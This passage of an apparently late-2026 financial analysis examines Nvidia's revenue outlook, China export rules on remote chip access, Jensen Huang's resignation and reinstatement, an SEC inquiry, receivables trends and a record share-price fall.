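That would be hard for them to do quickly, because rival chips face the same shortages of parts. Rivals can also grow without reducing Nvidia's sales, because customers wanted over $100 billion more from Nvidia than it expects to deliver. AMD or Google could meet some of that demand while Nvidia still sold everything it made. Competition is more likely to hurt Nvidia after fiscal 2028, when the companies now designing their own chips will have had time to secure parts for them.

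Nvidia's other defence is that almost half its Data Center revenue comes from outside the hyperscalers. Kress argued that these customers have no interest in designing chips and want a complete system that works. Huang said in August that this part of the business was growing by 100% a year. But these customers can leave Nvidia without designing their own chips. A government or an AI cloud company can buy finished systems from AMD, and a start-up can rent Google's processors by the hour.

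### If lenders pull back

The table shows estimates of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue, with one assumption changed in each row. Every estimate assumes that no other customer buys the equipment, which is pessimistic during a shortage.

| Assumption | Revenue (billions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia meets all the demand in customers' forecasts | $847 | 100% |
| Nvidia's forecast | $741 | 75% |
| Hyperscalers spend $1.1 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion | $682 | 61% |
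| Hyperscalers move 5% of their spending to rival chips | $676 | 60% |
| Half of the sales linked to supported laboratories disappear | $649 | 53% |
| Weekly sales stay at the January quarter's rate | $483 | 14% |

Tighter credit could cause several of these at once. Laboratories would lose access to new data centres, AI cloud companies would struggle to pay for racks, and hyperscalers might spend less to protect their credit ratings. Backlogs would also shrink if the customers behind them failed.

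Higher interest rates alone would probably not be enough. Suppose a developer borrows $48 billion of the $60 billion needed for a one-gigawatt site. A rise in the rate from 7% to 10% would add $1.4 billion a year in interest at first, about 12% of the estimated yearly cost of running the site. Tenants who are short of computing would pay that. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to finance some projects at any rate, and those sites don't get built.

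Nvidia responds that most of its buyers don't depend on difficult loans. Kress expected three-quarters of fiscal 2028 output to go to customers that have investment-grade ratings or backers with such ratings, and the rest to go to supported laboratories.

But cloud companies with excellent credit also rent to those laboratories. An investment-grade company that lost its largest tenant could still pay for its racks, but it would have less reason to order more.

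### How long a processor stays useful

Companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it, and each year's share is called depreciation. A longer estimate lowers that share, which makes each year's profit look higher. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused hyperscalers of using estimates that were too long. He argued that AI equipment lasts two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

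The companies disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Hyperscalers might buy $385 billion of Nvidia equipment in fiscal 2028. Depreciation on that equipment would be $64 billion a year over six years, or $128 billion a year over three.

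Nvidia replies that its processors last longer than their owners assume. In November 2025 Kress said that A100 GPUs shipped six years earlier were still in full use, thanks to improvements in Nvidia's software. Rising rental prices for Hopper chips in 2026 support her claim.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly measuring different things. A chip can work for six years and stay in use during a shortage without earning enough to justify its original price. Newer machines can also make a working chip unprofitable. A Vera Rubin rack seems to produce almost five times as much output per megawatt as the first Blackwell racks, so an operator with a fixed supply of electricity may do better to replace equipment that still works.

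Early replacement would help Nvidia's sales in the short term, as long as customers could afford it, but it would be a serious problem for those who had borrowed expecting their machines to earn money for longer.

How much the equipment's lifespan matters depends on what the machines earn. A one-gigawatt site costs about $12 billion a year if its equipment lasts five years and about $17 billion if it lasts only three. An operator with annual revenue close to the $50 billion in Nvidia's example would make a large profit either way. One that rented out 400,000 GPUs at $4.30 an hour would take in about $15 billion a year, enough to make a profit if the machines last five years but not if they last three.

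## China and the export rules

None of these forecasts includes sales of AI processors to China, once one of Nvidia's largest markets. Nvidia assumed no Data Center compute revenue from the country in its $130 billion guidance for the January quarter, according to secwatch.observer. It made the same assumption in August for the October quarter and for fiscal 2028.

Nvidia could still sell networking equipment or gaming chips in China without contradicting its guidance. The guidance's assumption about China also seems to cover only sales to Chinese customers, not sales to foreign companies that rent computing to Chinese firms from data centres in places such as Malaysia. A US rule of 19 November 2026 threatens those sales to foreign companies.

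Any revenue from selling processors to China would come on top of Nvidia's guidance, but such sales have been lower than investors hoped. In August 2025 Nvidia left the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, out of a $54 billion forecast, and Colette Kress said it could add as much as $5 billion if geopolitical issues receded, as Fortune (2025) reported. H20 sales in the forecast quarter were about $50 million.

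### What Nvidia earned in China

In fiscal 2025, the last full year before the H20 restrictions, Nvidia billed customers in China and Hong Kong for $17.1 billion, or 13% of its revenue. That total includes gaming chips. China provided 20% to 25% of Data Center revenue before the US tightened its limits on chip performance in October 2023, and a smaller share afterward.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened version of its Hopper chip, to stay within those limits. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, in the roughly ten weeks before the US began to require a licence. It couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The H20 was therefore bringing in $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter when sales stopped, around 15% of Nvidia's revenue at the time. Sales of $8 billion would be 7% of revenue in the quarter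 to October 2026.

Kress also estimated that Nvidia could compete for a Chinese data centre market worth about $50 billion in 2025 if the US let it sell chips like Blackwell there, according to VectorShift's summary of that August's earnings call. That is nearly three times the most Nvidia had ever billed in China in a year, so it is a poor measure of what the restrictions cost.

### The decisions since April 2025

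The US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, which led to Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for unwanted parts. In July officials assured the company they would grant licences, and in August they began issuing them. They expected 15% of the revenue in return, but according to VectorShift's summary, the government had published no regulation to put this into effect. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made such a payment hard to write into law.

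By then China was discouraging purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Apart from any security risks, Chinese officials have a reason to discourage purchases, because every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for Huawei and other domestic designers.

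President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, a full-strength Hopper chip with more than six times the H20's computing speed. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the change into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously refused licences for such sales by default, but now considers each application on its merits, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

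This time the government's share is a 25% tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. A tariff is a tax on imports, and this one can apply because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they have to pass through the US for testing before they go to China. If Nvidia paid the tariff on the full selling price without raising it, a 75% gross margin would fall to 50%.

The other conditions are harder to meet in a shortage. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the US. The exporter also has to certify that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers' orders for similar or more advanced chips. Blackwell and the H200 come from closely related TSMC production lines, and Nvidia has been telling investors it can't make enough for everyone.

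China could also refuse the chips. In February 2026 Kress told analysts that the US had approved small amounts of the H200 for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let them in. In November Nvidia was still leaving revenue from such sales out of its forecasts.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a processor can still use one over the internet. Suppose a Singapore company buys Nvidia racks, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory sends its data and software to Malaysia and gets back a trained model without any chip entering China.

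Since 2023 the US has required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied, but did not tell legitimate data centre operators to stop their existing activities. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy racks of these chips, but the company could keep renting them from another business.

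Chinese companies, including AI laboratories, had been renting chips in this way. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips.

### The rule of 19 November

The government released the new rule on 16 November, the day before Nvidia's results, and it took effect three days later. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export rule.

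BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence is for the chips, so Nvidia and the server manufacturers have to find out who their customers' customers are. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news brief on the work of a chip research firm, describes the rule slightly differently, as treating remote access as an export.

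"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A Rubin GPU does 35,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, so its rating is 140,000. The table shows how many GPUs reach the threshold if their ratings are added together.

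| GPU | Approximate rating | GPUs needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack falls just below the threshold, and two are well above it. At up to $100,000 a GPU, Chinese customers could rent less than $9 million of the newest equipment at a site before the site's suppliers needed a licence. Laboratories train large models on thousands of GPUs, so the rule covers practically all serious training. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work among buildings, because it also applies to data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

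The rule also applies to sites that already have their chips. An operator that was serving Chinese companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". An operator that takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can qualify for an exception if they arrive by 21 December.

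Systems that choose which products or videos to show users are exempt. This exemption could matter a great deal because large Chinese internet companies use GPUs for recommendations as well as for language models. The same rack can run both, and a supplier can't easily check which one a tenant is running.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It applies even if no Chinese company is involved. American companies are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, so Microsoft can keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for approval. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the US may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting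 imports from them.

### Why revenue by country doesn't show where chips go

Nvidia publishes its revenue by country, but the figures can't show how much of its equipment Chinese companies use. Until 2025 it assigned each sale to the country where it sent the bill. In the July quarter of that year, customers billed in China accounted for $2.8 billion and those billed in Singapore for $10.1 billion, more than a fifth of all revenue. Nvidia said that products billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere", as Fortune reported, and that American customers accounted for 99% of the restricted data centre processors billed there.

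During 2025 Nvidia switched to classifying sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. This removed the misleading Singapore figure, but the classification still describes the buyer. The table shows where four hypothetical sales would appear.

| Buyer | Where the racks run, and for whom | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company that pays through a Singapore office | Texas, for American firms | Singapore | United States |
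| Taiwanese manufacturer that builds servers for an American cloud company | Virginia, for American firms | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia, for its parent | Malaysia | China |
| Singapore cloud company | Malaysia, for a Chinese AI laboratory | Singapore | Singapore |

The new rule restricts sales like the one to the Singapore cloud company, which never appear as Chinese revenue. If the company bought its racks through a Taiwanese manufacturer, the sale would be counted under Taiwan. Nvidia could therefore report no revenue from China even if Chinese companies were using its chips heavily, and a rise in revenue from Singapore or Taiwan is not evidence that they are.

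### How much revenue is at risk

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how much revenue the rule threatens, and its disclosures don't contain enough information to make one. BIS gave no figure for the computing that Chinese companies were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). 东方财富网 listed the rule among the uncertainties about the November results. Nvidia nevertheless raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 the day after the government released the rule, and Kress repeated the forecast two weeks later, so the company's managers evidently didn't expect the rule to reduce total sales that year.

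The best outside figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If all that money would have been spent on building data centres, with two-thirds going to Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia would lose about $8.4 billion. That is 2% of its expected revenue in fiscal 2027, or 1% of its forecast for fiscal 2028. The loss from these deals should be smaller, because rental payments also cover electricity and the cloud company's profit. But the count covers little more than two weeks, and operators have until February to decide what to do about their existing customers.

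SemiAnalysis also found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At Blackwell's $25 billion a gigawatt, that would be about $38 billion of equipment, though older chips brought in less per gigawatt and the sales were probably spread over several years. The figure seems to refer to hardware inside China, which the licences for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries are meant to keep out. Adding these chips to the rented capacity would mix past sales with future ones.

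Nvidia could lose Chinese demand without losing revenue, because customers' forecasts for fiscal 2028 exceeded its expected supply by about $106 billion. If 5% of its Data Center sales that year depended on Chinese users, the rule could remove about $34 billion of demand, and other buyers could take those machines. Nvidia would run out of replacement orders only if the share exceeded 15%, provided that the forecasts are genuine.

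The rule could still cause some losses. A cloud company that built a site for a Chinese tenant may not find another quickly, and it may owe Nvidia money for the racks. If it has one of Nvidia's AI cloud agreements, it could ask Nvidia to rent the empty capacity. The rule would hurt Nvidia more once supply catches up with demand, because no other customers would be waiting to buy. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and keep running their finished models abroad, which would shift some business from Nvidia to Chinese chip designers.

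### Congress

Congress was close to adding further limits in early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the bills' supporters needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet published the final text, and the defence bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

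The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is meant to make exported chips traceable, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. China had already objected to all three in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A ban that began in December 2026 would last until at least June 2028, beyond the end of Nvidia's fiscal 2028. The company's forecast already excludes Blackwell sales to China, so the ban wouldn't lower it, but it would prevent those sales from adding revenue that year. The tracking requirement could affect far more of Nvidia's business, because it would also apply to chips for customers in other countries.

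The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. It would let BIS regulate remote access to computing power directly, instead of through the supply of chips. BIS could then act against a data centre that already had all the chips it needed, whereas the threat of future export restrictions works best on operators that want to buy more from Nvidia.

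## The change of chief executive and the investigations

Export controls were also part of a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, five days before the company published its October results, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. By early December, several official inquiries were open and Nvidia had withdrawn its conclusion that its internal controls were sound.

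### From resignation to reinstatement

The board opened an investigation on 8 November, after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. In Nvidia's statement that day, the directors expressed confidence in Huang and said they saw no reason to believe that the effort had compromised national security or company secrets. Two days later, Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to investigate.

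On 12 November Huang stepped down as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief, a job she had held since 2013. Harvey Jones, a director who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

On the earnings call of 17 November, Jones said Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*). Earlier that day, Huang had written publicly that he would be honoured to return. Jones replied that the board did not intend to reinstate him and had hired a search firm to find a successor. Jones took no questions about the resignation.

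The board also created a committee on national security and export controls that day. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. Nvidia said its existing national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive. Employees who check export sales can therefore report to the board without going through management.

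Six days after ruling out Huang's return, the board voted unanimously to bring him back. Nvidia said the board had met him several times and was satisfied with his candour. Senior US officials had also given the board information that made it confident his return posed no national security risk. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that President Trump, who had publicly called for the reinstatement, took credit for it.

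Kress went back to being finance chief only, and Jones stayed on as chair. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee.

The directors reinstated Huang before finishing their investigation of him, which they promised would continue. If the investigators find serious misconduct, the directors will have to decide whether to remove a chief executive they have just endorsed. One governance expert saw a "lack of courage" in the decision to reinstate him, according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*.

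### What depended on Huang

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and often dealt with the heads of its suppliers and customers himself. In 2024 Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said that Huang had asked him to supply HBM4, the memory that Rubin uses, six months early. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that Huang had asked him for more wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips.

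After the resignation, Elon Musk claimed that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026). Musk's companies buy Nvidia's processors, so he may know how it deals with customers, but he has no obvious way of knowing what it has signed with suppliers.

The claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments. The company has published a schedule for when most of that money is due, which it could hardly do for informal understandings. Kerravala reported that Kress also told analysts the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. A change of chief executive doesn't release Nvidia or its suppliers from signed contracts.

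But contracts don't settle which customer a supplier serves first when production falls short, or whether it will make more than it has promised. Huang asked SK Hynix for a favour of this kind. If Nvidia's supply depended on him personally, it was probably through these decisions.

Some customer deals have also begun without a binding contract. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Two months later Nvidia warned investors that the companies might never reach a final agreement. A new chief executive could have reconsidered such a plan much more easily than a signed order.

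Kress said on the November call that customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us", and that TSMC's leaders were at Nvidia's offices that week. Nvidia also raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 while Huang was away. Kerravala took this as evidence that the company could run without him in the short term. That seems right for existing orders, but eleven days was too short to show whether a successor could win new ones.

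Huang's relationship with Trump would have been harder to replace. In July 2025 the two men met at the White House, and within days officials promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20 in China. Trump's campaign to reinstate him in November is further evidence of how much access he had.

### The official inquiries

The table lists the inquiries that were publicly known by early December.

| Body | Subject | What it has confirmed | What remains open |
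|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and Commerce departments | Possible export violations involving Megaspeed | A criminal investigation of Megaspeed | Whether it will lead to charges or extend to Nvidia |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nvidia's disclosures and accounting, according to unnamed sources | Nothing | Its existence, scope and likely outcome |
| Three House committees | Huang's conduct, Megaspeed and national security | Interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel | Their conclusions |
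| Senate Banking Committee | Huang's testimony and the government's role | A public hearing planned for 3 December | Whether it will go on to subpoena officials |
| State of California | Whether China obtained advanced chips or confidential information | A subpoena to Nvidia | Its findings |

The California subpoena comes from Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

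The Justice and Commerce departments confirmed the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company, on 16 November. Lichtenberg reported that Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed has promised to work constructively with the government.

To convict a supplier whose customer diverted its chips, prosecutors would have to prove that the supplier broke the rules wilfully. Civil penalties are easier to impose, because the government can fine an exporter even for an unintended violation. What Nvidia's managers knew about Megaspeed, and when, would therefore matter most in a criminal case.

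House investigators questioned Huang under oath for about 12 hours on 1 December. He testified that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026). Members of both parties were sceptical, and Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, accused Huang of "willful blindness".

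The interview also raised doubts about the assurances behind Huang's return. Trump had said that Attorney General Todd Blanche confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had testified that federal investigators hadn't questioned anyone at Nvidia about the matter. If that is correct, the government had no evidence partly because it hadn't yet questioned the people most likely to have it. Meeks is an opponent of the president, so the transcript will be a better source than his account.

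Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Meeks plans to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Lawmakers also want to know why the administration approved chip sales to China. Those sales had been negligible, but Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data centre products there in the October quarter, according to IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026). That was only 2% of revenue, but Nvidia's August guidance had assumed no such sales, so they made up almost a third of the $7.8 billion by which revenue beat the guidance. Nvidia described its shipments of the H200, a Hopper chip, as "legal and authorized", according to Ma.

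### What is known about the SEC inquiry

The SEC regulates American securities markets and can bring civil cases against companies that mislead investors. Three news organisations have reported that it is investigating Nvidia, all relying on unnamed sources. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, summarised what each one found:

- The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 17 November. It described a civil investigation that includes whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.
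- Reuters reported on 20 November that enforcement staff were examining possible accounting issues. It cited two people briefed on the matter.
- The New York Times confirmed the investigation with its own sources. One of them described it as being at an early stage and said it might not lead to civil charges.

The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and Nvidia didn't respond to Reuters or the Times. Neither outlet could find out which accounting issues the staff were examining, and Reuters couldn't learn when the inquiry began.

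An inquiry very likely exists, since three outlets reported it from their own sources. Their reports give much less evidence about its subject. "Accounting issues" could mean anything from when a company records a sale to how it describes its customers in a footnote. Recording a sale on the wrong date can change reported profit, while an error in describing customers may leave every total correct.

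Both Reuters and the Times highlighted Nvidia's 2025 decision to classify revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which removed Singapore from its published figures. The Times found that Nvidia made the change after the newspaper's October 2025 article on Megaspeed. Nvidia said that headquarters gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". The change moved sales from one country to another but did not affect total revenue. Neither outlet established that the SEC is examining the change.

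Dina, citing the Financial Times, reported that revenue booked through Singapore was $104 billion when Nvidia stopped publishing the figure. This is probably a misprint, because Nvidia's total revenue was only about $47 billion in the last quarter for which it published a Singapore figure, and it attributed about $10 billion of that to Singapore.

In an SEC inquiry, staff collect documents and testimony, usually in private, and then either close the case or recommend charges. The commissioners vote on whether to bring them. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, and many end without action. Those that lead to charges often take years.

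In an earlier case, Nvidia paid $5.5 million in May 2022 to settle SEC charges over two quarters in its 2018 financial year. The SEC found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining was adding to sales of its gaming chips. Nvidia settled more than four years after those quarters, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC objected to the missing explanation, so the case didn't require Nvidia to restate its revenue.

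### Why the quarterly report is late

When Nvidia postponed its 10-Q in November, it gave no reason. The notice it filed on 4 December was more specific. According to Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, a newsletter on semiconductors, Nvidia gave three reasons:

- The board is still investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and whether anyone broke export rules.
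- Nvidia has found material weaknesses in its controls. Senior managers failed to report relationships that the conflict-of-interest policy required them to disclose, and staff didn't pass on reports from the company's hotline as they should have.
- Nvidia is checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and whether they raise any accounting questions.

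On 3 December Nvidia decided that investors should no longer rely on its earlier conclusions about its controls. The decision covers the annual report for fiscal 2026, the two quarterly reports after it, and the opinion on those controls by PwC, Nvidia's auditor. In the notice, Nvidia wrote that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone", as Dina reported.

A company's annual report normally contains two opinions from its auditor, one on whether the accounts are right and one on whether the company's checks would catch a serious error. Nvidia has withdrawn only the second opinion. Its past figures may be correct, but investors have less assurance that the company would have noticed if they weren't.

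Undisclosed relationships and hotline reports that staff didn't pass on matter to auditors checking revenue. Managers can override most ordinary checks, and employees are often the first to notice a false invoice or an unusual side agreement with a customer. When auditors can't trust senior executives to report problems, they have to test more transactions themselves, which takes time.

The Taiwan review could affect Nvidia's accounts more directly. Taiwanese manufacturers build many of the servers and racks that contain Nvidia's processors, so a large share of the company's products passes through the island. If some shipments broke the rules, Nvidia might have to set money aside for penalties. Nobody has published the value of the shipments under review.

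If Nvidia files the report by the extended deadline of 9 December, the SEC will treat it as on time. Huang and Kress must both certify the report and confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in controls and any fraud involving management. Huang will be certifying disclosures about failures that happened under his leadership.

### Receivables, inventory and the timing of sales

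Critics were questioning Nvidia's accounts a year before the SEC inquiry became public, though no public evidence connects their questions to the inquiry. In a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts, Nvidia answered several of these questions and rejected comparisons with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

The critics worried mainly that customers were taking too long to pay and that unsold stock was building up. Either can be a sign that a company is recording sales its customers don't really want. The table shows the money customers owed and the value of inventory, both in billions of dollars. It also converts them into days by comparing the first with the quarter's revenue and the second with the quarter's direct costs.

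| End of | Owed by customers | Days of revenue | Inventory | Days of direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $33.4 | 53 | $19.8 | 119 |
| April 2026 | $40.7 | 45 | $25.8 | 115 |
| July 2026 | $63.1 | 60 | $31.6 | 120 |
| October 2026 | $81 | 64 | $39.7 | 124 |

Nvidia's 2025 explanation of its inventory has held up well. It argued that companies often build stock before a new product or when they expect strong demand, and in 2026 it was preparing for Vera Rubin. The cost of the products it sold grew almost as fast as its stock, so its days of inventory barely changed. The overdue 10-Q should show how the stock divides between parts and finished goods. A large rise in finished goods would be more worrying, because customers were supposed to be waiting for them.

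Nvidia's answer on unpaid bills has held up less well. In 2025 the company said it was normal for its customers to take 53 days to pay. The drop to 45 days by April 2026 supported that, but over the next six months the figure rose to 64. If customers had paid as quickly in October 2026 as they did a year earlier, they would have owed about $68 billion, $13 billion less than they did.

Nvidia now attributes much of the increase to longer payment terms for customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Shipments of Vera Rubin near the end of the quarter are another possible cause, but they can't explain all of it. Even if customers hadn't yet paid for any of the $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment, they would still have owed $61 billion on the other $95.8 billion of sales, which is equal to 58 days of those sales, five more than a year earlier. The rest of the increase must come from longer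 terms, other products shipped near the end of the quarter or late payment, and only late payment would suggest that customers were struggling.

Critics also asked whether Nvidia was selling equipment before customers could use it. Some buyers had more than they could install. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings near a power supply. Nvidia could properly count such sales as revenue, since Microsoft had taken control of the chips.

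US accounting rules are stricter when a supplier bills for goods but keeps them in its own warehouse. The supplier can record the sale only if the customer had a good reason to ask for the arrangement, the goods are set aside and ready to deliver, and the supplier can't sell them to anyone else. Without those conditions, a company could raise its revenue at the end of a quarter by sending invoices for products nobody had yet agreed to take.

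Nvidia responds to the broader concern by saying that customers use what they buy. As evidence, it says that cloud companies' processors are fully used and that hyperscalers install new racks quickly. Neither point covers smaller buyers, which accounted for almost half of Data Center sales.

If Nvidia had moved sales forward into October, sales in the January quarter would be lower as a result. The slowdown implied by its guidance is weak evidence of this, because Nvidia usually forecasts too low and parts are scarce. The actual January results will be a better test, especially if the money customers owe falls relative to sales.

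## Why the shares fell in the week of Anthropic's listing

Nvidia's shares lost 23% of their value in the week when the first reports of an SEC inquiry appeared. The loss of about $900 billion was the largest weekly loss of market value on record, according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026). In the same week, Nvidia reported record revenue and raised its forecast for fiscal 2028, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time.

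### How a share can fall after good results

A share price reflects what investors think all of a company's future profits are worth today, so one good quarter that they largely expected may hardly change it.

News about risk can move a share price more than strong results do. Suppose investors think a share is worth $200 if the AI boom lasts and $80 if it ends, and they put the chance of its lasting at 75%. They will pay about $170. Strong results then raise the $200 value to $210, but other news cuts the chance to 50%. The share is now worth $145, 15% less than before, even though the company is doing better than expected.

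### From the record to early December

The table follows Nvidia's share price from its record close. Prices marked "about" are estimates based on reported percentage changes.

| Date | Price | Below the record | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $239.24 | | Record close |
| 13 November | about $163 | 32% | Day after Huang's resignation |
| 17 November | about $146 to $153 | 36% to 39% | Results, after the close |
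| 19 November | about $146 | 39% | Anthropic's first day of trading |
| 20 November | $125.53 | 48% | Reuters report on the SEC inquiry |
| 23 November, opening | $165.57 | 31% | Huang's reinstatement |
| 3 December | about $151 | 37% | Huang's Senate testimony |
| 4 December | about $139 | 42% | Missed deadline for the 10-Q |

The shares had been falling for weeks before the results. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic IPO investors get Nvidia's message* that on 17 November they were more than 36% lower than a month earlier. That month includes several weeks before Huang's troubles became public, so his resignation can't explain all of the decline. Ma counted seven losing weeks in a row to 20 November, starting in the week of the record.

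Huang's resignation probably made the fall worse. *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* (Phillips, 2026) described 20 November as the shares' seventh loss in a row. If that means trading days, the losses began on 12 November, the day Huang resigned.

Nvidia's shares initially rose after the results, by about 4% in late trading on 17 November and by more than 5% at one point, according to Oreskovic. They lost that gain the next day, when stocks fell broadly, as CNA's *Stocks slide despite bumper Nvidia profits, Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported. Over the 18th and 19th together, the shares fell by at most about 5% from their close before the results.

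Nvidia's shares then fell 14% on Friday 20 November, their worst day since January 2025, when they fell 17% in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model and investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. After that earlier fall, the shares took five months to pass their previous record.

By the close on 20 November, Nvidia's market value had fallen about $2.7 trillion from its record. It had been the world's most valuable company and was now fourth, behind Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet.

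About two-thirds of the fall from the record came before the week of the results. News that first appeared that week, such as Anthropic's trading debut, the SEC reports and the new export rule, can therefore explain at most about a third of the fall.

The following Monday the board reinstated Huang, and the shares opened 32% higher. They had lost some of that gain by the end of November but rose 2.7% on 1 December, when AI shares were generally recovering, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). They fell more than 3% the next day, after lawmakers said Huang's explanations hadn't convinced them.

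Inquisitr, which produces its articles with AI tools, reported that the shares fell another 7.8% on 4 December, in *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The table's prices for 3 and 4 December are calculated from that fall and a midday price of $139.58 from Faisal's *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (2026). Inquisitr put the shares almost 45% below their record, perhaps because they kept falling after the market closed.

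### Anthropic's first two days

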